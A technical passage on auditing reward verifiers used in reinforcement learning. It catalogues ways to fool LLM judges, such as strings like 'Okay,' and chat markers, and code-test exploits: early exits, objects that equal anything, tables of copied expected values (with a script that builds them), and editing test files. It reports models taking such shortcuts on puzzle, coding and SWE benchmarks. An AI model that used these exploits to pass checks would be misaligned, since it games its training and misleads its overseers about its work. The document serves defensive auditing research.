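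The strings come from a language model's own predictions, so a policy might write similar text by chance. Attacks that construct strings using gradients usually produce gibberish that a policy would almost never sample. A search takes 30 to 40 minutes on one A100 GPU for each judge and dataset.

The paper describes the verification step inconsistently. Its pseudocode checks each string only on the question that produced it, but in an appendix, every string is checked on all 50 questions. If the pseudocode is accurate, a string with a count of 1 may have come up in only one search and never been tested on the other 49 questions. Anyone reusing the method can avoid this problem by checking every string on every question.

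### Any of 936 strings, or one string

Li and colleagues ran the search on six general-purpose judges and four datasets, which makes 24 combinations. In 22 of them, more than 90% of the questions had at least one among the K discovered strings that fooled the judge (the "any-of-K" rate). The median rate for a single string was 30.3%.

The any-of-K rate is the share of questions on which the verifier accepts at least one string in the pool. The single-string rate is the share on which a policy would be rewarded if it wrote the same string every time, so it is the one that measures an output-level exploit.

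A single string can work on far fewer questions than a set of strings tried together. With Llama 3.3 70B on MATH, the top-ranked string worked on 32.7% of questions. At least one of the top ten worked on 61.5%, at least one of the top 70 on 71.0%, and at least one of all 936 on 99.85%.

An any-of-K rate can be high even if each string rarely works. If each of 936 strings worked on a random 0.5% of questions, about 99% of questions would have at least one string that worked. A policy that always wrote the same string would pass 0.5% of the time. To pass 99% of the time, a policy would have to match the string to the question.

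Some single strings do work on many tasks. The judge Qwen3-30B accepted "Okay," on 65% of AIME questions and 85% of MATH questions. This is strong evidence of an output-level exploit, and the judge's any-of-K rate of 100% adds little to it.

### Replacing the answer or adding to it

All these rates are for strings that replace the whole response. To test appended strings, Li and colleagues took the reference answer to a different question, put it in a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 12", and added a string at the end. Without a string, the judges accepted at most 2% of these answers.

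| Judge | String replaces the response | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |

Both columns are any-of-K rates averaged over the four datasets, so the rate for a typical single string would be lower. The two tests also used different numbers of questions and, for some judges, different sets of strings. For most judges, the drop is probably too large to be explained by these differences. A wrong answer that visibly disagrees with the reference seems to help most judges reject the output.

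The replacement test is still relevant to training because a policy does not have to attempt an answer. The appended test matters if another part of the reward, such as a check for a final number, requires an attempt.

### What a list of strings can miss

In Li and colleagues' tests, the ten master keys almost never worked on Omni-Judge. At least one of them worked on 0.34% of Multi-subject RLVR questions and on at most 0.01% of questions in each of the other datasets. But strings found by searching on other models worked on 49% of Multi-subject RLVR questions and on 96% to 99% of questions in the other datasets.

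Many of the effective strings contained the special markers that separate speakers' turns in a chat. The researchers removed every string with such a marker, a role name, or a word such as "answer" or "yes". On a separate pool of strings, this cut Omni-Judge's any-of-K rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also fools it. Stripping markers from responses before judging them could therefore protect Omni-Judge from much of this attack, but would give Qwen3-30B little protection.

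Two papers report conflicting results for Omni-Judge and General-Verifier. Zhao and colleagues found that a blank space alone fooled Omni-Judge on 49.4% of MATH questions, while Li and colleagues report 0.01% for all ten texts together. For General-Verifier on MATH, the rates are 66.8% for a blank space and 0.00% for all ten texts. Both papers print essentially the same prompts for these judges. The two teams may have read the verdicts differently, since both judges can write other text before the verdict, but neither paper explains the gap. An auditor should not rely on a published rate near zero for either judge.

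The model that suggests the strings also affects what a search finds. Searching with Omni-Judge produced only a few real errors, each with a count of 1, whereas the strings that worked across many questions came from general-purpose models. The policy, if available, is a sensible source of candidates because training can reward only what the policy writes.

Even a large pool can miss a whole class of strings, as tests on General-Verifier show. This verifier accepted the transferred strings on less than 4% of questions in every dataset. The researchers then tried ten texts that insert a false "Ground Truth Answer" heading into the response, and at least one of these worked on 32 of 100 MATH questions.

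### Training a judge to reject the strings

One way to fix the judge is to fine-tune it on worthless outputs labelled as wrong. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually introduces a solution without giving one. They added these to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained two judges, called Master-RMs. None of the ten master keys appeared in the added data.

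The smaller Master-RM accepted the ten texts 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. It agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. The added sentences account for only part of the low acceptance rate. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model but was trained on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained base model. When Li and colleagues tried the strings they had discovered on a Master-RM, at least one worked on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset.

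Li and colleagues fine-tuned judges on a mix of the discovered strings, correct answers and ordinary wrong answers. For Omni-Judge, they trained on strings found with Llama models and tested on 572 strings found with Qwen and Gemma models. They sorted the training strings into nine kinds, such as chat markers and copied headings.

| Strings used to train Omni-Judge | Any-of-572 rate on unseen strings |
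|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| All 265, sampled at random | 32.3% |
| All 265, each kind sampled equally | 10.0% |
| The 10 with the highest counts | 98.2% |
| 10 spread across the nine kinds | 4.0% |
| 50 spread across the nine kinds | 99.9% |

Training on the ten most successful strings left the judge far worse than no training, and so did training on 50 strings. The researchers attribute this to the mix of strings, since most of the extra ones in the set of 50 belong to two kinds. They trained on each of the small, spread-out sets only once, so the exact figures may not replicate. For two Qwen-based judges, training on randomly sampled strings worked well, with rates of about 0.5% on unseen strings.

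A later search with a new random seed produced 3,954 more strings. Against these, the better version of Omni-Judge had a rate of 12.3%, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 0.4% to 10.3%. Some of that rise may come from the size of the pool, because an any-of-K rate cannot fall as strings are added.

Li and colleagues also searched for new strings with the hardened judges themselves. None of 50 candidates fooled Omni-Judge and none of 807 fooled Qwen3-30B. If the candidates are independent, the 3/n rule puts upper bounds of about 6% and 0.4% on the success rates. The Omni-Judge result is weak evidence, both because only 50 candidates were tested and because a search with that judge had found almost nothing useful even before the training.

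### Why a zero does not cover copied answers

Suppose the developers repair the Python verifier to require proof that the last assertion ran and to reject objects that equal everything. Every output in the first table then scores 0/200, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on each output's acceptance rate.

A policy that copies each task's expected values into a table would still pass all 200 tasks. The probe cannot detect this because no single table works across tasks. The 1.5% bound applies to each fixed output in the test, not to the verifier's false-positive rate during training, when the policy can write a different wrong program for every task.

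The program that reads expected values from its own file would also still pass. The probe would detect this only if the auditor had thought to include that program. No fixed text would work for copied answers, so the auditor has to copy the answer separately on each task.

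## Testing a verifier for exploits that change with the task

Copied answers need a different table for each task, so a test for copying has to write a new output every time. If every function takes one simple argument, a short script is enough:

```python
import ast

def copy_answers(assertions):
    rows = []
    for node in ast.parse(assertions).body:
        call, expected = node.test.left, node.test.comparators[0]
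        name = call.func.id
        rows.append(f"{ast.unparse(call.args[0])}: {ast.unparse(expected)}")
    return f"def {name}(x):\n    return {{{', '.join(rows)}}}[x]"
```

Given the three assertions for `sum_even`, the script returns a program with the table `{1: 0, 5: 6, 7: 12}`, and given those for `count_vowels`, it returns one with `{'audio': 4, 'sky': 0}`. The script is a procedure p under the strategy-level definition, and its pass rate of 200/200 is the diagonal rate of the transfer matrix. But the script tests only copying, and the auditor had to think of copying first. Other tests start from the task, the test suite or the environment, and require less guessing about what the policy will do.

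### Renaming the objects in a puzzle

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) look for copied answers in logic puzzles by changing the names in the puzzle, a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound, and the model has to write a logic rule that explains the labels. In a minimal example, `train0` has a red car, `car0`, and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car, `car1`, and goes west.

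A genuine answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also write `eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`, which just repeats the labels. The ordinary verifier checks only whether the answer gives each listed train its label, so it accepts both. The test then works as follows:

1. The model writes one answer to the original puzzle.
2. The researchers make a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name. Here `train0` becomes `t1`, `car0` becomes `c1`, and so on. Colours and other attributes stay the same.
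3. The verifier checks the same answer against both versions.
4. An answer that passes on the original and fails on the copy counts as a shortcut.

The rule about red cars still picks out `t1`. The answer that repeats the labels fails because it includes only `train0`, which no longer exists, and so doesn't label `t1` as eastbound. The test requires only the model's final answer, so researchers can use it on models whose weights and reasoning are private.

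Renaming the cars matters as well. On one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote a rule of the form "a train goes east if it has `car0_1` or ... or `car10_1`". The rule identifies trains by particular cars, even though it looks general, so it would have passed if the researchers had renamed only the trains.

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty, with one attempt per puzzle.

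| Model | Shortcuts, basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved genuinely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

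The researchers found no shortcuts from Olmo 3 7B, or from eight models that they believe had no RLVR training. GPT-5 nano took a shortcut on 74% of the hard puzzles and solved 3% properly, so the ordinary verifier would have accepted about 77% of its answers, nearly all of them wrongly.

The verifier and the puzzles were the same for every model, but the count on hard puzzles ranged from 0 to 184. An auditor with only GPT-5's answers might conclude that the verifier was nearly sound. A script that writes out the labels, like the one for Python assertions, would expose the weakness without depending on any model's behavior.

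Renaming can also miss some exploits. A rule could list every eastbound train by its attributes, as in "a train with a short red car and a long blue one, or a train with ...". This rule names no object, so it would pass on both versions, even though it may generalize no better than a list of labels.

The method also must be adapted for Python. Changing the name `sum_even` doesn't break a copied table, because the table contains only numbers. The auditor has to change the inputs in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. For example, `reverse("abc") == "cba"` can become `reverse("xyz") == "zyx"`, which breaks a copied table but not a correct program.

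An early exit would pass on both versions. The test counts a program as a shortcut only if the two results differ, so it would count the exit as a genuine solution. It would do the same for the program that reads expected values from its own file, because that program would find the new values there.

### Tests that the policy has not seen

A more familiar way to catch copied answers is to hold out some tests. The auditor runs every program that passed the visible assertions on new inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference solution. For `sum_even`, the new tests could be `sum_even(6) == 12` and `sum_even(9) == 20`. The copied table fails both, while the off-by-one program fails just the first, because it is wrong only for even numbers. The share of new tests that a program fails therefore roughly indicates whether it contains a table or a bug, although a policy could make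 the two harder to distinguish by adding an honest attempt for inputs outside the table.

Where the new tests run matters as much as what they contain. If the verifier pastes them below the submitted code, as it does with the visible ones, the early exit ends the process before Python reaches them, and tests that never run cannot fail, as Reiter notes in *do llms cheat on benchmarks* (2025). It is safer to have a second process send an input to the submitted function, receive the result as plain text, and compare it with a value the function cannot read.

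| Program | Visible tests | New tests, same file | New tests, compared in a second process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early exit | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Object that equals anything | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Code that reads its own file | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Copied table | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Off-by-one bug | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The test in the middle column catches the program whose text changes with the task but misses the three that an auditor could submit on every task by changing only the function's name. A constant-output probe catches those three but misses the first, so running both covers all four, though not the bug's counterparts on other tasks.

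Extra tests can greatly change measured results. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, 80 times as many tests, which lowered models' success rates by up to 28.9%. Extra tests can also be wrong, especially if a language model writes them. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan had a model write tests to block known exploits in bug-fixing tasks. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct fix. An AI judge was poor at filtering out bad tests. Rajan was able to run 61 of the tests that the judge said would block an exploit. Of these, 31 did, 14 rejected the correct fix, and 16 accepted both the fix and the exploit. The auditor should therefore run each new test on a correct solution and a known exploit before relying on it.

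### Measuring leaks one task at a time

The off-by-one bug needs a different kind of audit, because finding it in `sum_even` gives no clue to what is wrong with the tests for `count_vowels`. Zhang describes an inexpensive way to look for such instance-specific false positives before training:

1. Take the model that training will start from and sample 16 programs for each task.
2. Run them on MBPP's original tests, which will supply the reward.
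3. Run them on the extra tests from the extended version of MBPP.
4. Flag the programs that pass step 2 and fail step 3, and use them to score how leaky each task is.

For the 250 training tasks, this means 4,000 programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that the extended tests rejected. The ranking of tasks by leakiness correlated at 0.80 with their ranking by false positives rewarded in later training, and at 0.79 after correcting for difficulty.

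A flag shows that the two suites disagree, which can happen even if the program is correct. Zhang inspected all 2,821 programs from the main model's training that the original tests had rewarded and the extra tests rejected. About 48% were definitely wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The shares for two other models were 45% and 63%. The extra tests also don't include all the original ones. The two sets share no tests on 313 of 378 tasks, so an auditor who uses only the extra tests can miss an error that the original ones would catch.

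Zhang found 55 wrong programs in the largest group of errors. No two were the same, and none showed signs of a deliberate exploit. A constant-output probe would find nothing in such a collection, and a script would have no procedure to repeat.

Sixteen samples can easily miss a leak. If the model writes a passing bug in 5% of its attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The audit also covers only what the model writes before training. If the model never copies expected values at that stage, a task can get a low leakiness score and still be fully open to copying. Even if the model wrote an early exit, the audit wouldn't flag it if both suites ran in the same exit-code harness, because the exit would pass both.

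### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid the problem of deciding which passing programs are wrong. Their tests conflict with the task description, as in Jose and Stastny's training environment, so a correct program should fail. The pass rate is then the model's "cheating rate". For `sum_even`, the auditor could replace a correct assertion with a false one:

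```python
assert sum_even(5) == 7   # the correct value is 6
```

Or the auditor could add the false assertion and keep the correct one:

```python
assert sum_even(5) == 6
assert sum_even(5) == 7
```

The two versions let different exploits through:

| Program | False assertion replaces the correct one | False assertion added |
|---|---|---|
| Early exit | Pass | Pass |
| Object that equals anything | Pass | Pass |
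| Table copied from the assertions | Pass | Fail |
| Table that also counts calls | Pass | Pass |
| Off-by-one bug | Fail | Fail |

When the false assertion replaces the correct one, the early exit and the copied table both pass, so the pass rate combines the two kinds of exploit. A transfer test on the passing programs would show how much each contributes. When the false assertion is added alongside the correct one, a plain table fails because it can't return both 6 and 7 for the same input. A program that uses a table would also have to count its calls, returning 6 the first time and 7 the second.

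*ImpossibleBench* has both versions, called "one-off" and "conflicting", of tasks from LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems) and SWE-bench (real bugs to fix in Python projects). On SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The gap may be partly due to copied values that work only in the one-off version. GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, where it works with a single file and few tools.

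Exploit rates depend heavily on the instructions. In *ImpossibleBench*, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's exploit rate on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from over 85% to 1%. The 1% rate is a poor reason to trust the verifier, because the same tests accepted the model's exploits under a looser prompt. To test the verifier directly, the auditor can submit an exit call and a copied table to the contradictory tests.

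A program can also pass the one-off version by accident. Suppose the auditor adds an assertion for n = 6 to the original three, and it expects 6 instead of the correct 12. The off-by-one program returns 6, so it passes because of an honest mistake. The auditor should choose a false value that a likely bug would not produce, or use the conflicting version, which no ordinary function can satisfy.

### Attackers that search each task

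An auditor can also have a language model attack the verifier. The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites an attacker that found a wrong patch which passes the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human developers have checked. The figure comes from the first version of Rajan's audit, and a later version lowers it to 22.4%. The corrected procedure has four steps:

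1. Claude Sonnet 4 writes patches that should pass a task's tests while changing what the program does.
2. The audit applies each patch in the task's own container and runs the tests.
3. The model receives the logs of failed attempts and tries again, for up to three rounds.
4. The audit compares every passing patch with the reference fix, by running both on inputs that could reveal a difference.

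The first version lacked step 4. It counted 14 of 49 tasks as hackable, nine of them in the first round. On three of the 14, the only passing patches behaved like the correct fix, which leaves 11 hackable tasks. An attacker can easily produce correct code when told to write wrong code. In later runs with an attacker that never saw the reference, 28 of 91 passing patches matched the reference, perhaps because the model remembered the fix from its training data.

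The rate also depends on the attacker and on the definition of a wrong patch. It is 16.3% if a person must have labelled the patch as a hack, and 8.2% if the patch must misbehave on an input that the bug report mentions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which saw 30 lines of the reference fix, found hacks on 28 of the 49 tasks in one run and on 35 in at least one of three runs. Its rate was 32.0% when it didn't see those lines, a condition closer to that of a policy in training. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these rates describes SWE-bench Verified as a whole.

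Rajan later attacked four newer benchmarks with Sonnet 5.5, once with only the information an agent would have and once with the tests visible as well.

| Benchmark | Tasks with a confirmed hack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 23 of 100 | A query rewriter that is a table of the 16 tested queries |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 9 of 112 | An encoder whose output only the same process can decode |
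| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 2 of 62 | A Lean proof that disables part of the proof checker |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 1 of 67 | A decoder that regenerates the grader's random test data |

The query table is another example of the copying exploit. The encoder's flaw probably doesn't carry over to unrelated tasks, while the trick in the Lean proof might work on any task with the same checker. Each adds one to the count of hackable tasks, so the auditor still needs a transfer matrix to tell them apart.

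An attacker asked to "change the program's behaviour" may not try an early exit or other attacks on the test harness, so the auditor should ask for those separately. Rajan did so on Terminal-Bench 4.1, and the only harness attack that worked was the Lean trick.

A successful attack also doesn't mean that models will use the same exploit. On DeepSWE 1.1, where 8% of tasks had a hack, Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. The 8% and 0.9% figures are both lower bounds. Only language models judged which patches were wrong.

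### Taking away what the policy reads

If copying depends on readable tests, hiding the tests should stop it. An auditor can run the same policy on the same tasks with and without a suspected source and compare the pass rates. For the 200 Python tasks, the results would be:

| Change to the environment | Early exit | Copied table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200/200 | 200/200 |
| Hide the assertions from the policy | 200/200 | 0/200 |
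| Require proof that the last assertion ran | 0/200 | 200/200 |

Each change stops one exploit and leaves the other working, so together they show which one a policy relies on. Programs that don't use an exploit may also fail more often once the assertions are hidden, because the assertions help explain the task. The auditor can limit this by showing different examples in the prompt, such as `sum_even(3) == 2`, and keeping the graded assertions hidden.

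Real environments have less obvious sources. The models in *Maco-RL* found existing solutions in packaged copies of the software, a package manager's caches, version histories and build folders. In one early run, they did this in 12.33% of all attempts at CodeWorld, a set of tasks that ask for new features in existing software, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. If the policy could have solved none of those tasks honestly, removing the sources would have cut its rewards by about 43%. An auditor who saw only the reward curve would have attributed those rewards to programming skill.

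Besides removing these sources, the developers isolated the test files and restored them before grading, so that a policy couldn't pass by editing the tests. This also protects against a constant exploit, since a policy could make the same edit on every task, such as emptying the test file.

### Holes that an attack does not find

For the science benchmark, Rajan also gave an attacking agent up to an hour per task and told it to try at least three kinds of attack without reading the tests. It scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then altered the reference solutions' outputs without using a language model, for example by scaling numbers, shuffling rows or filling columns with a constant. Of 40 graders, five accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations of the minimum were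 missing. The attacking agent had finished four of these graders' five tasks and failed on all four.

The 3/n rule would put an upper bound of about 5% on this agent's success rate on similar tasks, but it doesn't limit the share of tasks that some other procedure could exploit. Nobody can sample at random from all the procedures a policy might learn, so a result of zero successes applies only to the procedures someone tried. Renaming objects or hiding files has the same limitation, because the designer must first guess which names or files an exploit depends on.

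## What learnability arguments assume about the exploit

A verifier can have a flaw that no training run exploits, so it helps to know which exploits a policy is likely to learn. One argument is based on how often an exploit earns a reward. The early exit earns a reward on all 200 Python tasks, so every training step can reinforce it, while the off-by-one bug earns a reward only when training draws `sum_even`. The policy should therefore learn the early exit long before it learns to exploit the bug.

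Copying answers also earns the reward on every task, but the rewarded text is different each time, so it is less clear whether the learnability argument applies. An update that makes `{1: 0, 5: 6, 7: 12}` more likely on `sum_even` doesn't help on `count_vowels` unless it also makes the policy more likely to copy there. The argument assumes that updates on different tasks all strengthen the same thing, which is a much safer assumption for a fixed text than for a procedure such as copying.

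### A toy model

A toy model shows how much depends on this assumption. It is an illustration, not a published result. On each task, the policy either uses the exploit, with probability p, or makes an honest attempt. A single number θ sets that probability:

$$p = \sigma(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

The exploit earns the reward at rate s, and honest attempts earn it at rate q. The expected reward is ps + (1 − p)q. Since dp/dθ = p(1 − p), the gradient is:

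$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(s-q)$$

The exploit grows whenever s is larger than q, but slowly while it is rare. With s = 1 and q = 0.3, the gradient is 0.007 at p = 1% and 0.175 at p = 50%. If each visit to a task moves θ by η times the gradient, the number of updates that take p from 1% to 50% is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta(s-q)}\int_{0.01}^{0.5}\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2} \approx \frac{108}{\eta(s-q)}$$

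With η = 1, this is about 155 updates.

Suppose a run has 500 tasks and draws 4 per step for 500 steps. That makes 2,000 visits, or 4 per task. If all tasks share one θ, every visit moves it, and p reaches 50% after about 39 steps. If each task has its own θ, only the 4 visits to that task move it. Those visits raise p from 1% to 1.03%, and reaching 50% would take more than 19,000 steps.

GRPO makes the early growth faster. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows, for an idealized case, that GRPO's expected update is the plain gradient divided by the standard deviation of the task's reward. If the policy can't solve a task (q = 0) and uses a perfect exploit 1% of the time, this division raises the gradient from 0.0099 to 0.0995. It doesn't change the contrast between 2,000 updates and 4.

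### How far an update carries over

Real policies fall somewhere between these extremes. Let k, from 0 to 1, measure how much an update on one task raises the exploit's probability on another. An update that moves one task's θ by some amount moves every other task's θ by k times that amount. Over the whole run, each task then gets the equivalent of 4 + 1,996k updates.

| k | Equivalent updates per task | p after 500 steps |
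|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 24 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 204 | 96% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 99.9% |

A k of about 0.08 is enough for the exploit to reach 50% by the end of the run. So when there are many tasks, even a weak connection between them can matter more than what the policy learns from each task separately.

When the exploit is identical text, k could plausibly be high, because the exit call is the same few tokens after every prompt and the prompts are similar too. When the exploit is a procedure, such as "copy the expected values", k is high only if the model already represents the procedure as one choice. An update can then make the whole procedure more likely, even though it produces different tables on different tasks. Otherwise the update mostly makes one particular table more likely. Reasoning written before the code could raise k, because a sentence about returning the visible values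 can be nearly the same on every task.

Pretraining may largely determine whether a model has such a choice. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that trained models stay close to the pretrained model, which favours solutions near the initial representation. That finding is about honest problem-solving, but if the same holds for exploits, training will often amplify an existing copying habit and seldom build one from scattered successes.

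A procedure's success rate s also depends on how reliably the policy carries it out. The exit call is hard to get wrong, but a policy that tries to copy may misread an assertion or forget a bracket. If copying succeeds in 60% of attempts, s − q falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and p takes about 360 shared updates to reach 50% instead of 155. Once honest attempts succeed more than 60% of the time, the gradient makes copying less likely.

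### Measurements of gradient overlap

A formula in Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, shows what k corresponds to in a real network. If the policy takes a small step on output y for task x, the log-probability of output y′ on task x′ changes by approximately:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

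A is the advantage of y. The last part is the dot product of two gradients, and k is roughly the ratio of that dot product to the first gradient's dot product with itself. If the gradients have equal length, this ratio is their cosine similarity. Unlike k in the toy model, it can be negative.

Ge and colleagues measured this similarity for 4,950 pairs of prompts while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. The gradients were nearly orthogonal at the start, which means a k close to zero, and became increasingly coupled during training. Nguyen and colleagues found the same trend indirectly. Computing the dot products would have taken too much computation, so they tracked how much each update changed the probability of answers to problems outside the batch. These changes grew during training and increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to those problems.

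Two other studies compare outputs to the same prompt:

- *BPPO* (2026) reports that two correct answers to one GSM8K question have much more similar gradients than answers to different questions, and so do two incorrect ones. A correct and an incorrect answer to the same question do not.
- *Learn from the Gap* (2026) compares answers with the same advantage to the same geometry question, and finds that those sharing more tokens have more closely aligned gradients. This is some support for a high k with identical text, although an exit call would have to carry over to a different prompt.

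Similarity between whole training runs is a poor guide to k, because two runs can change different parameters and still help with the same tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained copies of one model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. The parameter changes had cosine similarities of only about 0.00001. Yet training on one subject raised accuracy on the others by 2.3 points on average, and training on mathematics raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%.

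Zhu and colleagues also note that the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so any part of the gradient that all the outputs share cancels. If one output in a group exits early and three are honest, the update depends on how the exit differs from the honest attempts. For an exit call, that difference is much the same on every task. For copied answers, it could lie mostly in the decision to copy, which other tasks share, or mostly in the copied numbers, which change from task to task. None of these studies measured the overlap for an exploit, so there is no published value of k for either kind.

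### When tasks share a direction

A mathematical analysis by Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, comes closest to the toy model. It concerns training without a verifier, in which the policy earns a reward for agreeing with its own majority vote. Such training can end with the same answer to every problem. In Ding's model, each of N problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds between them are:

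$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

Here u_i belongs to problem i alone, v is a parameter that all problems share, and λ is the strength of the connection. Each u_i receives 1/N of the training signal, while v receives it from every problem. A visit to one problem moves that problem's log-odds in proportion to 1 + λ² and every other problem's in proportion to λ². In the toy model's terms, k = λ²/(1 + λ²), so a λ of 0.3 is enough to give the k of about 0.08 that the exploit needed above.

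The comparison is limited because different problems can pull v in opposite directions under majority voting, and Ding studies how a small imbalance grows. If an exploit has s above q everywhere, every task pushes the shared parameter the same way from the beginning, so it should grow more easily.

Ding also trained a small Transformer with majority-vote rewards. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. Larger training sets made collapse worse. Gradient overlap at the start of training ranked the runs by risk but underestimated how often they would collapse, partly because the overlap changed as the network learned. An auditor who measures a low k before training therefore can't assume it will stay low. The experiment also concerns a single answer given to every problem, so it provides little evidence about procedures.

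### Whether the policy ever writes the exploit

Training can only reinforce what the policy samples. If the policy samples an exploit with probability p, a group of G outputs contains it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, the same formula as for a constant-output probe.

With groups of eight, one task gets 32 outputs over its 4 visits, and the whole run produces 16,000. If p stays fixed, the chances are:

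| p | One group of 8 | One task, 32 outputs | Whole run, 16,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.3% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% | over 99.9% |

The last column applies to both the early exit and copying, since either can first appear on any task. An instance-specific bug can appear only in the 32 outputs on its own task. If k is high, one success makes the exploit more likely on every task, including those where the policy would almost never have found it. If k is near zero, a policy that copies a table on one task still has to discover copying again on the other 499.

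### Planted exploits in arithmetic

Much of the research on verifier errors can't test these arguments, because it assumes that errors are random. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use two fixed error rates, as Rad and colleagues do. With the earlier rates of 10% for false positives and 5% for false negatives, and honest attempts that are correct 30% of the time, a deliberately wrong output has s = 0.10 and an honest attempt has q = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.355. No exploit can beat honest work in this model, as long as the two error rates sum to less than 1. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a phrase that makes acceptance more likely breaks the assumption of random errors.

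Egashira and colleagues planted that kind of error. They used the DAPO algorithm to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of three to six decimal numbers. Training ran for 500 steps, each with 64 sums and four outputs per sum. No sum appeared twice, so the policy could benefit from an exploit it had learned only if the exploit carried over to new sums.

They then tested the trained models on 500 new sums:

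| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Always correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Results were similar with two other training algorithms, across three random seeds, and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Wrongly rejecting correct answers did much less damage than wrongly accepting incorrect ones. Even rejecting every answer written in English delayed learning but didn't prevent it. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

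"Certainly" and "python" both earn the full reward on every sum, so s = 1 for each, and the policy learned to exploit both. But learning "Certainly" left the models far better at arithmetic than before training, while learning "python" almost completely destroyed the ability. The difference comes from the behaviour the models learned along with each word. "Certainly" opens a normal worked solution, which is usually right. "Python" came with the code and arbitrary numbers described earlier, so rewarding the word also rewarded making up results.

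The toy model treats exploiting and honest work as alternatives, which fits "python" better than "Certainly", because a policy can write "Certainly" and still add correctly. Once it writes the word every time, every output earns a reward of 1, so the reward no longer reinforces better arithmetic and accuracy stops rising. When the researchers used a correct verifier on one step in ten, the models usually kept writing the word but still got better at addition. With "python", the correct verifier prevented collapse only when they used it on every second step.

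### Conditional advantage

To predict which triggers do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues give each trigger t a score, which they call its conditional advantage. It is a simple average:

$$C(t) = \text{mean}\{A^*(y) : y \text{ contains } t\}$$

A* is the advantage each output would get from the ideal verifier V*. If one output in a group of four is correct, it has an A* of +1.73 and each wrong output has an A* of −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct output and one wrong one, C is +0.58. If it appears only in wrong outputs, C is −0.58. A positive C means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average at the actual task.

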